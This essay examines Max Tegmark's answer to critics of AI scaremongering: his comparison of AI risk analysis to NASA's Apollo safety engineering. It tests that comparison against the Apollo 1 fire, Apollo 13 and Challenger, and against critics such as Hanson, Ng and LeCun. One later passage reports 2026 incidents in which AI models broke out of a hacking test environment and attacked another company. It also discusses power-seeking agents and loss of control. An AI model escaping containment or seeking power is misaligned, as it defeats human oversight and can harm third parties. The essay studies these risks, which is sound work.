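# Max Tegmark's reply to the charge of AI scaremongering: "safety engineering" and the Apollo comparison

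## What did Tegmark say, and what accusation was he answering?

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist and a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He first worked in cosmology and later moved his research group from physics to artificial intelligence. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, above all AI. The institute is probably best known for its March 2023 open letter, which urged AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to Time's profile *Max Tegmark*.

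Critics have long accused Tegmark, and others who warn about the dangers of AI, of scaremongering. His usual answer is that imagining how a technology could fail is "safety engineering", the discipline of finding how a system could cause harm and changing its design or operation to prevent it. He adds that NASA did this before it sent astronauts to the moon. He gave this answer in 2017 and again, in much the same words, in 2026.

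Tegmark uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that matches human intelligence at all tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in all respects. He explained how AGI might lead to superintelligence in his 2018 TED talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, transcribed on Amara. Once machines can do AI research, further progress would come mainly from machines and could be much faster than human research. He called this possibility controversial.

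### The alarmism charge

In its general form, the accusation is that people who warn of catastrophe from AI spread unfounded fear. It predates Tegmark's reply, and those who make it also call such warnings fearmongering, Luddism (after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s) and, more recently, doomerism.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made the accusation most publicly. It gives an annual Luddite Award to what it considers the year's worst anti-technology ideas. On 21 December 2015, ITIF (2015) published ten nominees, listing first the "alarmists" touting an AI apocalypse and naming Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking as examples. After a month of public voting, the alarmists won with 27 percent, ahead of nominees such as the states and localities that had banned red light cameras. Anyone could vote, so the result tells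 us little about public opinion. ITIF (2016) announced the result on 19 January, describing the winners as "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries who stirred fear and hysteria".

Despite the name of the prize, ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite. He granted that hardly anyone invested as much in AI as Musk, including in research to make it safe. But he argued that doomsday talk frightens policymakers and the public, which erodes support for research and adoption. ITIF (2016) returned to the theme in June, warning that myths about AI could inspire fears that hold back the technology and, with it, economic growth.

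Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was then at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had a different complaint. In an interview that the site Fusion ran on 27 February 2015 (the date given in Robohub's *The case against killer robots*, 2015), he said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In the longer version, in Splinter's copy of *The case against killer robots*, he explained that people might colonize Mars in hundreds of years and that overpopulation there might then be a serious problem, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now." Ng saw no realistic path from the software he was shipping to anything malevolent, and he worried more about job losses.

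A year later, at a conference in San Francisco, he shortened this to "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. The short version sounds like plain mockery, but the original is a claim about what researchers can usefully do now.

The charge of alarmism covered several different complaints, and answering one does not necessarily answer the others. Calling people "Luddites" accuses them of hostility to technology. Atkinson worried that warnings do damage whatever their motive, and Ng that they come far too early.

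Tegmark's first reply to ITIF answered the charges one at a time and did not mention the moon landing. He wrote it with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and it appeared three days after the nominations. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) responded to the Luddite label by pointing out that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had also worried about superhuman machines. If those two are Luddites, along with Musk and Bill Gates, they wrote, "then the word has lost its meaning."

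They observed that AI had attracted more investment than ever in the two years since the debate intensified, including a billion dollars for OpenAI. That doesn't prove the warnings had no effect on funding, but it makes Atkinson's fear look weak. They also argued that the hardest safety questions might take decades to answer, so work should start long before anyone needs the results. They said their goal was to keep AI research going, and ended with "This is not Luddism, but common sense."

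### From the fire extinguisher to the moon

Tegmark makes his case for preparing early on pages 93 and 94 of *Life 3.0*, published in August 2017. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the passage at length in his Overcoming Bias review, *Tegmark's Book of Foom*. Tegmark writes that humanity has kept its technology beneficial by learning from mistakes. People invented fire, repeatedly got it wrong, and then invented the fire extinguisher, fire alarm and fire department. This worked because accidents were few and limited enough for the benefits to outweigh the harm. But technology keeps getting more powerful, and eventually "even a single accident could be devastating enough to outweigh all the benefits". He notes that some people would already put accidental nuclear war in that class.

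Tegmark concludes that society should become "more proactive than reactive", meaning that it should focus more on preventing accidents before the first one happens than on learning from them afterward. He closes by saying this is why "society invests more in nuclear-reactor safety than mousetrap safety."

This passage makes the argument without mentioning Apollo. The Apollo comparison comes from interviews and talks Tegmark gave from 2017 onward, in which he said that thinking through AI failures is the same kind of activity as NASA's preparation for the moon landing. He also uses "safety engineering" more narrowly in the talks, where it means only the proactive kind. The book counts trial and error as an approach to safety engineering too, though one to rely on less as the stakes rise.

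On 5 September 2017, Tegmark talked to the American public radio network PRI (2017) about fire extinguishers, seat belts and airbags, and called learning from mistakes "a terrible strategy" for nuclear weapons or superhuman AI. He gave his fullest statement of that year the same month, in an interview with the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. The passage also circulated in a post shared by Wayne Radinsky, *Just because we don't know quite what will go wrong* (2017). In it, Tegmark describes safety engineering as thinking hard about possible failures in order to prevent them. He said many people conflate this with alarmism, but that the leaders of the Apollo program "weren't being alarmist" when they thought through everything that could go wrong with a crewed rocket to the moon.

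Tegmark told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that "some people misconstrue this as Luddite scaremongering", and that to him it was simply safety engineering. In that interview, *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence*, he applied the comparison to nuclear weapons as well as AI. He likened the world's leaders, with their 14,000 hydrogen bombs, to a kindergarten class with a box of hand grenades. Speaking to GeekWire, he used the reply to defend Musk, whom ITIF had singled out. He found it "hilarious" that people took Musk for a doomsayer. He said that thinking through what might go wrong is "basic engineering" and is how people got to the moon.

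By the end of 2017, Tegmark's reply was more or less fixed. At a cybersecurity event in Boston on 12 December, which the Michael Dukakis Institute wrote up as questions and answers, he said that what critics called scaremongering was known at MIT as safety engineering, and that in the Apollo program it had "guaranteed success of the mission". He recommended a "red team" approach, in which a group looks for weaknesses in its own side's plans.

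Tegmark also used Apollo in that talk to make a second point, which is easy to confuse with the safety argument. Borrowing a metaphor from his FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn, he compared technology in general to a rocket, which needs power, steering and a destination. The metaphor is about having goals and doesn't depend on anything NASA did about safety.

The best-known version of Tegmark's reply is probably the one in his 2018 TED talk. He said people sometimes tell him, "Max, shhh, don't talk like that", because they consider it Luddite scaremongering. He replied that before Apollo 11 NASA "systematically thought through everything that could go wrong" when you put people on top of explosive fuel tanks and launch them "somewhere where no one could help them". The last detail matters because he thinks neither a moon mission nor AGI allows a second chance. A moment earlier, in Amara's transcript,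 he had spoken of getting things right the first time, which "might be the only time we'll get."

In June 2018, Tegmark repeated his answer to the scaremongering charge almost verbatim in a VentureBeat interview (Wiggers 2018, *Physicist Max Tegmark on the promise and pitfalls of artificial intelligence*). He added that "the real threat is complacency", by which he meant a refusal to plan. To illustrate why learning from mistakes is not always enough, he said nobody would want to look at thousands of mushroom clouds after an accidental nuclear war and resolve to learn from the mistake.

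Eight years later, at a 2026 MIT Media Lab symposium, Tegmark used almost the same wording, though the insults he was answering had changed. According to the transcript published by Masters of Scale, he asked whether NASA's planning was "doomerism", "Luddite scaremongering" or "anti-innovation". He also cited the nuclear reactor on MIT's campus, saying he had had "zero nightmares about it blowing up" because people had worked through everything that could go wrong and designed it so that it wouldn't. The reactor serves him better than Apollo in one respect, because it makes explicit that somebody has to change the design after imagining the failure. He then went straight on to regulation, complaining that a sandwich shop faces stricter checks than an AI company.

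The claim about NASA varies in strength across these versions. In the *IEEE Spectrum* passage, thinking ahead "ultimately led to" success. In the Boston version it "guaranteed" success, at TED it "ensured" it, and in VentureBeat's text it was "required". Something can be required for success without guaranteeing it. The reply depends only on the modest claim that careful planning was a normal and useful part of the work. "Guaranteed" may be just rhetorical emphasis, but taken literally and applied to AGI, it would mean that enough forethought makes AGI safe.

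The Future of Life Institute offers the same defence with a different comparison in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. The page lists as a misconception the idea that only "luddites who don't know much about AI" worry about it. It argues that people need only think the risk non-negligible to support a modest investment in safety research, just as a homeowner buys insurance without expecting a fire. It also says that Ng does care about AI safety, though readers who know only his Mars quotation may think otherwise, and that he puts nearer problems first because he expects advanced AI later than others do.

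### The argument in steps

Put together from the book and the talks, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Imagining failures in advance is a normal part of building dangerous systems.
2. When a single accident could outweigh all of a technology's benefits, learning from mistakes no longer works.
3. Advanced AI is such a technology.
4. So imagining the failures of advanced AI is responsible, not alarmist.

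The Apollo comparison supports step 1 well. Nobody thinks an engineer hates rockets because she asks what happens if the engine won't restart. Wanting a machine to work is a good reason to study how it breaks, and that is a sufficient answer to the word "Luddite". Steps 1 and 4 are both about attitude, meaning what sort of person looks for failures and why.

Step 2 is close to arithmetic. Reactive safety requires at least one accident to learn from, and if that accident does more harm than the technology will ever do good, even one is too many. Hanson is "not at all convinced" that technology in general calls for ever more proactive effort. He thinks nuclear power is a particularly bad example, because excessive proactive regulation has arguably killed it. His point is fair, since precaution can also do harm. But step 2 requires only that some technology meet the condition, not that there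 be a general trend. Hanson recognizes this, since he goes on to say that Tegmark has to treat future AI as a "huge outlier".

Step 3, that AGI is dangerous, is a claim about the world that Tegmark has to defend. NASA's engineers did not have to argue that their fuel tanks were explosive. Someone who expects AGI to be centuries away, or to arrive gradually, with small accidents that people can correct along the way, may accept steps 1 and 2 and still find the warnings overblown. Describing the warnings as safety engineering doesn't show such a person that the fear is justified.

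Tegmark does offer relevant evidence for his warnings. At TED he cited surveys in which most AI researchers expected AGI within decades, and he argued that a very capable system with goals unlike ours would be dangerous even without malice. Hanson was "underwhelmed" by the case in Tegmark's book that AI could suddenly improve itself and leave everyone behind.

The Future of Life Institute's own *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* argues that past technologies are not much of a guide to how AI will behave, because none of them could outsmart their makers. If so, the moon landing can show that looking for failures is respectable, but not how likely a superintelligence's failures are.

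How much evidence step 3 needs depends on what it has to justify, and the insurance comparison is more useful here than the rocket one. If a precaution costs *c* and lowers the probability of a disaster of size *D* by an amount *p*, then in simple expected-value terms it is worth buying when *p* × *D* is greater than *c*. If the disaster would cost a million times as much as the research, the research is worth funding once it cuts the chance of disaster by more than one in a million. A small risk can therefore justify a modest research budget, while a more expensive measure needs a larger *p* or a larger *D*. This calculation is easy to abuse, because almost any precaution passes if *D* is big enough. The result therefore depends heavily on *p*, that is, on whether work done today would really lower the chance of a disaster that may be decades away. Ng expressed doubt about this in the long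 version of his remark about Mars.

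## Is this how NASA got to the moon?

Tegmark told his TED audience that NASA "systematically thought through everything that could go wrong" before Apollo 11. NASA did work systematically, but "everything" is an overstatement. In 1967 three astronauts died in a ground test that nobody had classed as dangerous, and in 1970 three more nearly died from a failure that NASA had considered and accepted.

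### Failure modes and effects analysis

Much of the systematic part consisted of failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from the parts of a machine and works upward. Apollo had its own written version by August 1966, NASA's *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966), for finding the hardware that contributed most to unreliability and to danger for the crew. Under the US military's standard, *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis*, engineers begin early in the design phase, when changes are still fairly easy. The method goes roughly like this:

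1. List the parts and what each one does.
2. Ask how each part can fail. A switch, for instance, can stick open or stick closed.
3. Trace what that failure would do to the subsystem, the spacecraft and the crew.
4. Rank the failures by severity, and usually by likelihood too.
5. Redesign the part, add a backup, or record why the risk is acceptable.

Engineers look especially hard for single-point failures, where one broken part is enough to lose the mission or the crew.

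One example is a thermostatic switch in Apollo's oxygen tanks. The service module, which supplied the crew's oxygen and electricity, had two tanks. Electric heaters inside kept the pressure up as the oxygen ran down, and the switches were meant to turn the heaters off at about 80°F. If a switch sticks open, its heater stops and the pressure may drop, but the crew can draw on the other tank. If it sticks closed, the cold oxygen in a fairly full tank keeps everything cool, but in a nearly empty tank the heater can get hot enough to ruin the Teflon insulation on nearby wires. The bare wires can then spark, and Teflon burns in dense oxygen. The worst case is the loss of the tank and perhaps the crew. An inexpensive remedy is to use a switch that can interrupt the highest voltage anyone will apply to it, and to test it at that voltage.

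That version relies on hindsight from the 1970 investigation. According to NASA's *Report of Project Management Panel*, a 1968 summary of single-point failures covered the rupture of an oxygen tank. NASA's engineers accepted the risk because the oxygen supply had a backup and they considered a rupture unlikely.

### The arithmetic of many parts

"Unlikely" has to mean something very strict in a machine this complicated. Suppose a spacecraft has 1,000 essential parts, each of which works with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance that they all work is *r* multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

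- If each part works 99.99% of the time, 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905, or about 90%.
- If each part works 99.999% of the time, 0.99999^1000 ≈ 0.990, or about 99%.

So if each part fails only once in 10,000 uses, the spacecraft still fails about one time in ten. The Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice* (1988) applied the same reasoning to the space shuttle. Even if each critical failure had a probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of something going dreadfully wrong was 1.22%, which implies about 1,200 separate ways to fail.

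Backups greatly reduce risk if they fail independently. If two oxygen tanks each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing both is one in a million. But if a bursting tank wrecks its neighbor half the time, the chance of losing both is about 1 in 1,000 (two tanks that might burst, each at 1 in 1,000, times a half), so the backup gives almost no protection against losing all the oxygen. These probabilities are invented, but on Apollo 13 the failure of one tank did cause the loss of the other.

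### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in the Apollo 1 capsule when it caught fire on the launch pad. The rocket had no fuel, but the cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure and many combustible materials close to possible sources of ignition. An electrical arc most likely started the fire. Pressure from the fire kept the crew from opening the inner hatch, and toxic gases killed them.

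The organizations in charge of the test "failed to identify it as being hazardous", according to the Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* (1967). They had therefore prepared no procedure for escaping a fire inside the capsule, and no fire, rescue or medical teams were standing by. *Moonport*, a history of Apollo's launch facilities, records that the Kennedy Space Center's safety office considered this finding the key to the whole report. NASA had precautions for hazardous tests but didn't apply them because it hadn't classified this test as hazardous. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968) also blamed the contractor for not recognizing the hazard.

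The Apollo 204 Review Board also found bad wiring, leaking coolant that could burn, and no design features for fire protection. Nobody had vibration-tested a complete flight-ready spacecraft. When the contractor delivered the capsule, 113 significant engineering orders were still outstanding. The science of 1967 was enough to address all of these problems, but people had either not considered them or not finished the work.

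NASA made large changes after the fire. In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Harry Jones of NASA's Ames Research Center lists less combustible material, provisions for escape and rescue and, in later spacecraft, an atmosphere like the Earth's. Jones adds that reliability became a concern at every level and that working engineers could challenge a design at any time. Investigators also reproduced the fire in a full-scale mock-up and recommended that NASA use such tests to measure fire risk. Apollo 11 flew two and a half years after the fire, in a spacecraft that NASA had changed because three people had died, which is reactive safety in Tegmark's terms.

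### The Apollo 13 oxygen tank

After the fire, engineers also reviewed the service module's high-pressure oxygen system but missed the fault in the tanks. The Apollo 13 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations* (1970) trace the fault to a change in voltage. The original 1962 specification called for heaters running on the spacecraft's 28 volts. In 1965 the prime contractor revised it so that the heaters could also run on 65 volts from ground equipment, which pressurized the tanks faster. The tanks' maker, Beech Aircraft, kept the old switches, which were rated for 30 volts. Both companies and NASA overlooked the mismatch, and no test required a switch to open at 65 volts.

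For years this did no harm. Ground crews ran the heaters only when the tanks were fairly full, so the switches stayed cool and never had to open. Then in March 1970, during launch preparations, one tank wouldn't empty in the usual way, probably because a jolt at the factory had displaced a loose filling tube. The ground crew instead boiled the oxygen off by running the heaters for about eight hours. As the switches started to open, the current arced across them and welded them shut. Parts of the heater assembly probably reached about 1,000°F, which badly damaged the insulation on the fan wires. A meter on the control panel would have revealed the problem, but nobody was checking it for that.

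Managers investigated the tank before launch. According to NASA, they concentrated on the loose tube, calculated that it could cause a short circuit of only 7 millijoules, and judged this harmless apart from the possible loss of a gauge. Their analysis was careful, but the tank failed in a different way. Two of the senior people who approved the tank did not know about the factory jolt or the eight hours of heating.

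A safety assessment in February 1970 found no open items that should hold up the flight, and at the flight readiness review NASA staff judged all *known* single-point failures acceptable. Essentially identical tanks had already worked on several unmanned flights and on every crewed mission from Apollo 7 to Apollo 12, according to the Apollo 13 Review Board's *Review and Analysis of Apollo 13 Accident*.

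Nearly 56 hours into the flight, the damaged wires short-circuited and set fire to their insulation. The tank failed, the second tank began to leak, and the service module lost power. The Apollo 13 Review Board blamed "an unusual combination of mistakes" together with a deficient design. Standard FMEA is poor at catching combinations like this because it mostly considers failures one at a time. A loose tube, an underrated switch and an improvised procedure might each look tolerable when listed separately on the worksheet.

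The rescue is better evidence for planning. The crew moved into the lunar module, which NASA had designed to support two men for two days, and it now had to support three men for four days. An emergency checklist for cutting its power use was already on board and needed only minor changes. But none of the three checklists for starting up the lunar module suited the emergency, and engineers on the ground had to improvise an adapter for its carbon dioxide filters. Most of the steps for re-entry came from procedures that NASA had already developed and tested for other purposes. The investigators concluded that it was not practical to prepare procedures for "every possible contingency". That directly contradicts Tegmark's "everything", though the rescue also shows how much preparation for one emergency can help in another.

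### Did NASA give up on the numbers?

People often say that NASA stopped estimating the overall risk of Apollo because the answer was too frightening. In Jones's version, an analysis put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent", and NASA's administrator ended the work because "the numbers could do irreparable harm."

The outline of the story is well supported. Bell and Esch (1989), in *The Space Shuttle*, wrote that NASA relied on design-oriented techniques rather than probabilistic risk analysis until the Challenger accident. Boyer (2018) said in a NASA presentation that the agency tried such analysis in the 1960s, thought the estimated risk too high and abandoned it. The details are less certain. NASA's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide* introduces the story with "Legend has it", refers to a calculation "of some sort" and gives the result only as "a very low success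 probability value". The 5 percent figure is probably best treated as an anecdote.

NASA dropped the estimate for the mission as a whole, but it didn't give up numbers altogether. In 1970 Beech was still producing mathematical models and reliability predictions for its tanks under its contract, as NASA noted after the Apollo 13 accident.

If somebody did calculate a 5 percent chance of success, the figure was badly wrong for the spacecraft that eventually flew. NASA attempted seven landings and made six. With a 5 percent chance each time, the odds of doing at least that well are about one in ten million. But the record doesn't show that Apollo was safe. Nine crews flew to the moon and all came home, yet if every flight had carried a one in ten chance of killing its crew, the chance of nine safe returns would still have been 39 percent (0.9^9 ≈ 0.39). The strongest version of Tegmark's claim,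 that safety engineering "guaranteed" success, therefore goes well beyond what the flights can show.

### Challenger: a failure that engineers had foreseen

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. An O-ring, a flexible seal in one of the booster rockets, had failed and let out a jet of flame. NASA had known about the weakness for years but had put off a redesign. Just before the launch, engineers warned that the weather was much colder than on any previous flight, and managers overruled them.

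The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarizes, came to think that managers had mostly followed the rules, contrary to the usual explanation that they broke them under pressure to launch. They had formally classified the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk, and each time a shuttle returned with eroded seals, the erosion looked more normal. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". If she is right, the case is more troubling for the Apollo comparison than if managers had been reckless, because they approved the danger through the official safety process.

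Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman examined the gap in an appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. He pointed out that if the true risk was much higher than the official one, flights would show "troubles, near failures" before a disaster. The eroded O-rings were trouble of that kind. NASA lost two shuttles in the program's 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

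Jones (2018), in *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle*, calls the Apollo-era decision to drop risk analysis the "ultimate cause" of the shuttle accidents, because it let designers accept dangers they hadn't measured. That may be partly right, but measuring a risk doesn't protect anyone if people can disregard the result. Jones also reports that an early shuttle study found that solid rocket boosters had failed about once in 40 launches, but NASA chose to assume 1 in 1,000.

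### How much was foresight?

Apollo's safety work divides fairly clearly into proactive measures and responses to accidents, though nobody can put a percentage on each. Backups, failure analysis, unmanned tests and emergency checklists were proactive, and without them a machine with so many essential parts would hardly have worked. Serious fire protection came after a fatal fire. After Apollo 13, investigators recommended removing exposed wiring from contact with the oxygen, fixing an alarm system in which one warning could block another, and making the lunar module a better lifeboat.

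Tegmark is therefore right in the modest claim that looking for failures in advance was a normal and valuable part of Apollo. But NASA also needed accidents it could recover from, and Tegmark argues that advanced AI may not allow any. His defenders could reasonably answer that if such a capable agency missed this much, AI developers should be even more careful. That answer uses Apollo as a warning, though, whereas Tegmark presents it as a success.

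### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The two cases are alike in some important ways. Both involve people hurrying to build complicated systems in which small faults can combine, and both may leave little room for rescue. The Apollo 204 Review Board wrote that once the capsule left the Earth's environment, the crew was "totally dependent" on it. Tegmark's phrase "somewhere where no one could help them" is a little too strong, though, since Mission Control helped the Apollo 13 crew a great deal.

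The differences mostly make AI the harder case:

- NASA was building a specified machine. Its engineers had drawings and parts lists, so they could at least begin an FMEA. Developers train an AI model instead of assembling it from parts with assigned jobs, and nobody can list what each of its billions of parameters does.
- The physics was known. After Apollo 13, engineers welded the same kind of switch shut in tests and showed that an arc could ignite the insulation. No comparable theory predicts how a system more capable than its makers would behave.
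- NASA could fly without a crew first. AI developers can test their systems before release too, but a test of a superintelligence might be dangerous in itself, and a system that recognized the test might behave differently in it.
- Apollo put three volunteers at risk on each flight. They knew the work was dangerous and chose to do it. An AI catastrophe of the kind Tegmark fears would fall on everyone, including people who had no say, so a level of risk that was tolerable for Apollo would be far too high.
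- One agency could stop the launch. Kennedy's safety office even had the authority to halt some operations while they were under way. No single body has that power over AI worldwide, and a company that stops may just watch a competitor carry on. Challenger is a reminder that the power to stop is worth little if the people who hold it have already decided that the risk is acceptable.

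## Does the comparison show that the danger is real?

An engineer who lists a hundred ways for a rocket to fail hasn't shown that any of them is likely. Failure analysts treat likelihood as a separate question. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace the failures that could lead to human extinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, but they note that aircraft crash and industrial systems break down too, and that failure modes alone don't make AI an existential threat. Tegmark's critics have said much the same about his warnings, though not all for the same reason.

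### Working on a machine that nobody has built

In 2017 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, objected that safety work was premature because nobody knew what the eventual system would look like and researchers therefore had nothing to work on. His objection differs from Ng's joke about Mars, which was about how researchers should spend their time.

Tegmark answered in *IEEE Spectrum* that not knowing exactly what will go wrong is no reason to stop thinking about it. Apollo partly supports him. When President Kennedy announced the goal in 1961, NASA hadn't yet decided whether to land one large spacecraft or send down a small lander, but its engineers already knew that the crew would face vacuum, radiation and a very hot re-entry either way. But nobody in 1961 could have predicted that a supplier would leave 30-volt switches in a tank that ground crews would heat at 65 volts.

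AI researchers have identified a possible hazard that comes with the task. An agent with almost any goal will do better if it has resources, keeps running and avoids interference, so a capable enough agent may seek all three without any malice. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) build their study, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, around this possibility. It is less certain than the heat of re-entry. Sienicki and Sienicki accept the reasoning up to a point but add that not every capable AI must seek power.

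A hazard analysis can also begin without a parts list. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a method from safety engineering that treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts ask who or what controls a process and how that control could fail. They include the organizations around an AI model as well as the model.

Much of LeCun's objection is out of date. Developers can now examine capable AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and some have already caused trouble. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking skill had broken out of their test environment and attacked another company. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that observers called this the first real-world loss of control, although the immediate consequences were limited. Anthropic disclosed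 breakouts the same month. According to Harvard's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), OpenAI blamed rogue agents, while Anthropic blamed human error involving an evaluation partner.

In October, Tegmark debated the OpenAI case in a New York Post video with Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and the first head of the Allen Institute for AI. Etzioni (2026) wrote in *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark* that they disagreed about whether it was a case of rogue AI or human error. In August, Etzioni had argued in *Murphy's Law of AI* that the summer's break-ins were entirely predictable, and that limiting what an agent can access would do more to prevent the next one than better alignment (giving the AI the right goals).

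The two diagnoses are less opposed than they sound. Justin Cappos, a New York University professor, explained in NYU's *What Went Wrong* that a model will pursue its assigned goal by any available means unless its developers have explicitly trained it not to. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also reduced the models' guardrails for the test. So the models did something nobody had asked for, and people had made it possible. Human error was behind the Apollo 13 accident too, and NASA still redesigned the oxygen tank.

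The diagnosis matters for predicting the next accident. If a leaky test environment explains the breakout, better containment should prevent a repeat. If the models were actively looking for ways around their restrictions, containment that holds today may fail against a more capable model. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, worries that self-serving hype about rogue AI steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. That is a sound engineering concern, because before Apollo 13 managers carefully studied a loose tube while the real damage was in the wiring. Tegmark and Etzioni agreed that companies can't be left to regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need, which is sensible on either diagnosis.

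The breakouts give engineers something to work on, which answers LeCun, but they don't show that an AI accident would be final. People survived them and could learn from them, as reactive safety requires. Anyone who expects AI to go wrong in small, correctable ways can fairly cite the breakouts as evidence.

A milder complaint about timing remains. According to an analysis from Brookings, the Washington think tank, AI firms are not close to building a system that could threaten humanity and more urgent risks deserve most of the attention, though protective measures will become necessary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise found only early signs of the relevant abilities, at levels too low for a loss of control, which it defines as a situation in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. But it also warned that managing the risk could take substantial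 advance preparation, which is the better argument for starting early. If the preparation takes ten years, people have to begin ten years before they need it, when the danger will still look remote.

### A takeoff in days

Robin Hanson objects to the idea that AI is so unlike other technologies that its first serious accident could be its last. *Life 3.0* opens with a story in which a small team builds a system for programming AI. The system starts out below human level but becomes superhuman at that job within five hours, and within months the team has used it to take over the world. Tegmark later discusses two features of such scenarios that he acknowledges are controversial. One is a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from below human level to far above it in days. The other is a "unipolar outcome", in which a single entity ends up controlling the Earth.

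In his Overcoming Bias review, Hanson finds remarkably little argument for either. He writes that technology has mostly improved gradually and that the leading team has usually had only a modest lead. Under those conditions, it makes sense to wait for concrete problems before working to prevent them. Tegmark suspects that a simple design for a general mind exists, but Hanson sees no reason to give that suspicion much weight. People don't learn that way, since students mostly pick up particular skills and are notoriously bad at transferring them. Hanson accepts that a team could stay ahead if it found a way to grow fast enough, but that is little evidence that anyone is likely to find one.

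Events since 2017 have partly supported both Tegmark and Hanson. Neural networks of one broad type, trained on enormous amounts of text, turned out to have a wide range of skills, which fits Tegmark's suspicion better than Hanson's doubts. But they needed vast amounts of data and hardware, and no team has a large lead over the others. Two rival companies disclosed breakouts by their models in the same month, which doesn't fit the scenario of one secret project that nobody else can match.

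Tegmark's defenders can drop the fast takeoff and still argue that AI is dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slow loss of control, in which people and institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI until they have no realistic way of taking them back. This can happen without any single decisive incident. The slow version avoids Hanson's objection, but it weakens the argument for proactive safety, because people would have time to notice and correct mistakes. Anyone who relies on it has to explain why people would fail to do so. Perhaps competition would stop them, or perhaps each step would look harmless, as each eroded O-ring did before Challenger.

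Hanson's remark that excessive regulation arguably killed nuclear power raises a separate problem, which is that caution can also do harm. If he is right, society lost the electricity that the missing reactors would have generated and suffered the harm done by whatever people burned instead. That society spends more on reactors than on mousetraps doesn't show that it spends the right amount on either. Delaying AI would do a similar hidden harm, because some benefits would arrive late or never.

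### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The programmer Maciej Ceglowski had suggested a different comparison in October 2016, in a talk he published on his site, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei, forced together hard enough, can fuse into magnesium and release energy:

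¹⁴N + ¹⁴N → ²⁴Mg + α + 17.7 MeV

Here α is an alpha particle, a helium nucleus. The reaction would spread only if the burning air produced energy faster than it lost it, so the physicists at Los Alamos compared the two rates and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Ceglowski says they could be confident because the laws governing nuclear reactions were "straightforward and fairly well understood".

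In one respect this is a better precedent for Tegmark than Apollo, because people checked beforehand for an accident that nobody could have learned from. But they could check because they had the equations to work out an energy balance. Ceglowski breaks the case for a runaway superintelligence into premises, including that thinking minds exist, that brains are ordinary matter, that minds far smarter than ours are possible and that an AI would want to redesign itself. He finds the first ones easy to accept and mocks the idea of self-improvement. Even someone who accepts all the premises has no equivalent quantities to compare.

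Witt (2025) draws a similar contrast in *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*. Physicists concluded within months of discovering fission that it could power a bomb, but a decade of debate has not produced similar agreement about the dangers of AI.

Tegmark has responded by asking for the calculation. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which he wrote with three colleagues at MIT, names the probability that a superintelligence escapes human control the "Compton constant". The name comes from the physicist Arthur Compton, who supposedly supported the 1945 test after estimating the chance of igniting the atmosphere at less than 3 in 100,000, a story Tegmark and his co-authors call apocryphal.

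Tegmark wants companies to produce such a figure before they build superintelligence. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said, according to PC Gamer, which also reported that he had calculated the danger at 90 percent. The demand is reasonable in principle. Engels and colleagues point out that American rules already require nuclear reactors to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance from the known failure rates of pumps and valves and decades of operating records, but an AI company would need a different basis for its figure.

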